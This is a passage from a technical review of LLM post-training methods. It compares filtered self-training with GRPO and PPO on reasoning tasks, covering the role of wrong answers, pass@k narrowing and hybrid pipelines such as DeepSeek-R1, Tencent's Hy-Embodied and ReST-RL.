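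Chaudhry then tested how much of the gap came from old samples. Three rounds of filtering, each with 64 new samples per problem from the latest model, scored 3.2 points higher than a single round. This closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap, leaving GRPO 7.7 points ahead. The 3.2-point gain is uncertain because the three rounds also involved more training steps, and because it is close to the variation between machines mentioned earlier.

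The remaining 7.7 points have several possible causes that the experiment doesn't separate. GRPO trained on failures as well as successes, compared answers within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry notes that the result covers only one artificial task, one model and LoRA training. In the main comparison, the filtering method drew its samples once and had no cap on solutions per problem, so easy problems dominated its training data. It also barely improved on the untrained model's greedy accuracy. The experiment therefore shows only that GRPO beat a weak form of filtering.

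### How these results fit together

The experiments disagree much less once their settings stand side by side:

| | Havrilla and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | GSM8K, about 7,500 | About 860,000 | 73 to 100 |
| New samples for filtering | Each of two rounds | Every iteration | Once, or three times |
| Reinforcement learning baseline | PPO with LoRA | GRPO and PPO | GRPO with LoRA |
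| Filtering compared with the baseline | 2 to 4 points ahead of PPO | 0.2 to 0.8 points behind GRPO, with clipping | 8.4 to 10.9 points behind GRPO |

Xiong and colleagues had enough problems for about 840 iterations, so their filtered model rarely had to train on an old solution, and new problems kept the training data varied even as the model's outputs became more uniform. In Chaudhry's single-round filtering, the model trained on the same stored solutions four to eight times. GRPO also reused each of the 100 problems about 24 times, but the model wrote new solutions each time, so the training text changed as the model did.

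The weights on easy and hard problems probably matter too. In the earlier example of two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05, an uncapped filter gives the easy one 18 times as much weight. With GRPO in groups of eight and answers of equal length, correct answers to the easy one get on average only about 1.8 times as much total weight. This fits Chaudhry's finding that GRPO gained most on hard problems. However, Xiong and colleagues didn't cap the number of solutions either, and RAFT++ still came close to GRPO. The imbalance may do more damage when a small set of problems is reused many times.

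Samineni and colleagues' result is compatible with both explanations, since their filtered method resamples and includes failures. The most useful missing experiment would be to run filtered training on Chaudhry's task, drawing new samples at every step and keeping a limited number of solutions per problem. If this closed the gap, GRPO's advantage on that task would come from its data; otherwise, its use of failures would be the most likely cause.

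### What the wrong answers contribute

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem from the current model. They trained one copy of the model only on the right solutions and another only to make the wrong ones less likely. Training only on right solutions is in effect filtered self-training with constantly refreshed samples.

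Training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on correct answers improved its accuracy on one attempt, but it fell behind the original model when both had more than eight attempts. Training on wrong answers improved pass@k at nearly every $k$ up to 256. It also brought accuracy on one attempt close to GRPO's, although the training included no correct solutions.

The reason lies in what each update does to the tokens that the model didn't write. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit and converts the logits to probabilities. Zhu and colleagues work out how training moves the logits. If the model wrote token $y$, with probability $\pi_y$, in a correct answer, the logits change in proportion to

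$$\Delta z_y = \pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\pi_v\,\pi_y \;\;\text{for every other token } v$$

For a wrong answer, both signs flip. (The logarithm in the supervised loss removes the common factor $\pi_y$ but leaves the directions unchanged.)

Suppose the next token can be "7" or "2", each the start of a correct solution, or "6", the start of a wrong one. One step of size 1 has these effects:

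| | "7" (correct) | "2" (also correct) | "6" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| After rewarding "7" | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| After penalising "6" | 56% | 20% | 23% |

Rewarding "7" and penalising "6" both make the mistake less likely. But rewarding "7" also makes "2" less likely, although it is just as good, while penalising "6" leaves the probability of "2" roughly unchanged. Over many updates, training with rewards alone concentrates the model on the solutions it happened to sample early. Xiong and colleagues saw this loss of entropy in RAFT++. Zhu and colleagues also found that entropy fell fast when they trained on right answers, but stayed near the untrained model's level when they trained on wrong ones.

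The effect of a penalty depends on the model's current probabilities, because the probability taken from one token goes to the others in proportion to their current share. If 99% of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, penalising one of them mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. This may explain an apparent conflict with Xiong and colleagues, who found wrong answers harmful in some cases. In basic policy-gradient training, removing problems where all four answers were wrong improved the reward more than any other single change, while removing problems where all four were right did little.

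The models used in the two studies fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models with strong mathematical training, while Xiong and colleagues ran this test on the small Llama model, which began at 13.1%. In Xiong and colleagues' main results, the basic policy gradient scored 1.6 points higher than plain RAFT on Qwen but 1.7 points lower on Llama, so penalties helped the model that already had better alternatives.

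GRPO drops such problems automatically, because a group in which all answers have the same reward gives every answer an advantage of zero. With eight samples per problem, this happens 66% of the time at a pass rate of 0.05, 43% of the time at 0.9 and less than 1% of the time at 0.5. GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and the selection adjusts as the model changes. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, the share of groups with uniform rewards, which produce no training signal, rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end.

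Xiong and colleagues conclude that this hidden filter is GRPO's main strength. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, changes the basic policy gradient only by removing uniform groups. It scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO. However, one of their own tests doesn't fit this conclusion. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives uniform groups a weight of zero, but it failed to raise the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Something about the weights within mixed groups must also matter.

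Chaudhry predicted that filtering would recover most of GRPO's lead if it used the same problems, chosen in advance, but training on this curated set didn't help.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then using these as the failures. This would remedy the uninformative penalties on hopeless problems, but it adds another model to train.

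### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, unlike filtering, can take a model beyond what it already writes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when each had many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Distillation from a stronger model, however, did add new patterns of reasoning.

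Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%. After training, it always solves one problem and never the other. Its accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

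The other experiments gave mostly similar results. In Chaudhry's table the untrained model has the highest pass@64, though its score of 98.0% on 100 problems left hardly any room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO and PPO generally fell below the base model at 256 attempts with Qwen2.5-Math. They also trained Qwen3 4B with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. Its accuracy on one set of competition problems rose to 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, compared with 94.5% for the original model in its reasoning mode. GRPO therefore recovered an ability the model already had, whereas filtering, which trains on right answers alone, brought no improvement.

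The narrowing isn't inevitable. Zhu and colleagues' model trained on wrong answers matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts. They also found that training on both right and wrong answers, with more weight on the wrong ones, gave better overall pass@k results than GRPO and PPO. Among the filtering methods, ReST-EM also raised pass@k, perhaps because its few rounds, restarts from the base model and cap on solutions slowed the loss of variety.

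Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. With enough attempts, a model can succeed by guessing. A guess that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k also depends on an arbitrary cut-off for the number of attempts. If training raises a problem's pass rate from 0.01% to 50%, users will see this as a new ability. Strictly speaking, the base model could already solve the problem, but it had only a 2.5% chance of doing so in 256 attempts.

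*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim to Yue and colleagues for reinforcement learning with a curriculum, which usually means problems arranged in order of difficulty. The order could matter because GRPO has nothing to learn from when a group of attempts contains no right answer. At a pass rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight contain a right answer. If training on easier problems first raises the pass rate to 5%, about a third of the groups will contain one. The model could then learn to reliably solve a problem that the base model would almost never solve in 256 attempts.

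Filtering can also do this, since repeated rounds can bring a hard problem into the training set in the same way. The evidence that ordinary GRPO mostly makes existing abilities more reliable seems strong. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general can do no more than that, because the result depends on which problems the model practises on and in what order.

### Training with both

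Developers don't have to choose. DeepSeek-R1's team, as described above, used filtered samples to link two stages of reinforcement learning.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a model from Tencent for robots and other physical tasks, which takes images as well as text:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on existing data, including a small set of worked reasoning examples.
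2. Run GRPO with checkable rewards, such as the overlap between a predicted box and the true one.
3. Sample four answers per question from the resulting model and filter them.
4. Fine-tune the pre-trained model from step 1 on the roughly one million examples that remain, along with ordinary question-and-answer data.
5. Run GRPO again.

The Tencent team gives two reasons for the filtering stage. First, reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to cover a wide range of questions, and sampling from a model that already reasons well takes less. Second, reinforcement learning leaves a model with a narrow range of outputs, so the team uses the model's solutions as training data and discards its weights. ReST-EM restarts from the base model for a similar reason.

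In step 5, the team trained separate copies of the model on two kinds of reward and then merged the copies' weights. Rewards that measure precision, such as the distance from a target point, favour short, decisive answers, while all-or-nothing rewards favour longer reasoning.

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, put the filter before GRPO and use it to choose starting points. In each round they sample several solutions to every programming problem and drop the problems on which the rewards hardly vary. From the best solution to each remaining problem, they take the first few lines and add them to the prompt. GRPO then trains the model to continue from there, alongside the original prompts. For a solution of $L$ lines, the chance of keeping the first $j$ is

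$$P(j) = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^{L}}\,\alpha^{\,j-1}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and four lines, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, from the shortest opening to the longest. Favouring short openings leaves more of the solution for the model to generate.

Starting the model from a stored opening addresses the shortage of right answers on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time from the beginning and 20% of the time from a good opening. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer then rises from 8% to 83%. The model learns only from the new text it writes after the opening and is never trained to copy the opening. ReST, however, trains the model to reproduce the filtered text.

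Zhoubian and colleagues report better results on programming benchmarks than with plain GRPO or with DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed rewards. Their complete system also trains a value model and uses it to search for solutions at test time, so its overall lead isn't due to the new starting points alone.

The case for Tencent's filtering stage is harder to judge. The finished model averages 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a smaller model from the previous generation, but the two also differ in architecture and training data. The filter is stricter than DeepSeek's basic check for correct answers. A language model also rates the reasoning, and the team favours questions on which the four samples agree. Both rules should remove some lucky guesses. But the samples agree more often on questions the model already answers reliably. At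 a pass rate of 90%, all four samples are right 66% of the time, while at 20% this happens about once in 600 tries. The examples that link the two stages therefore probably include few of the hard problems on which GRPO gained most in Chaudhry's experiment.
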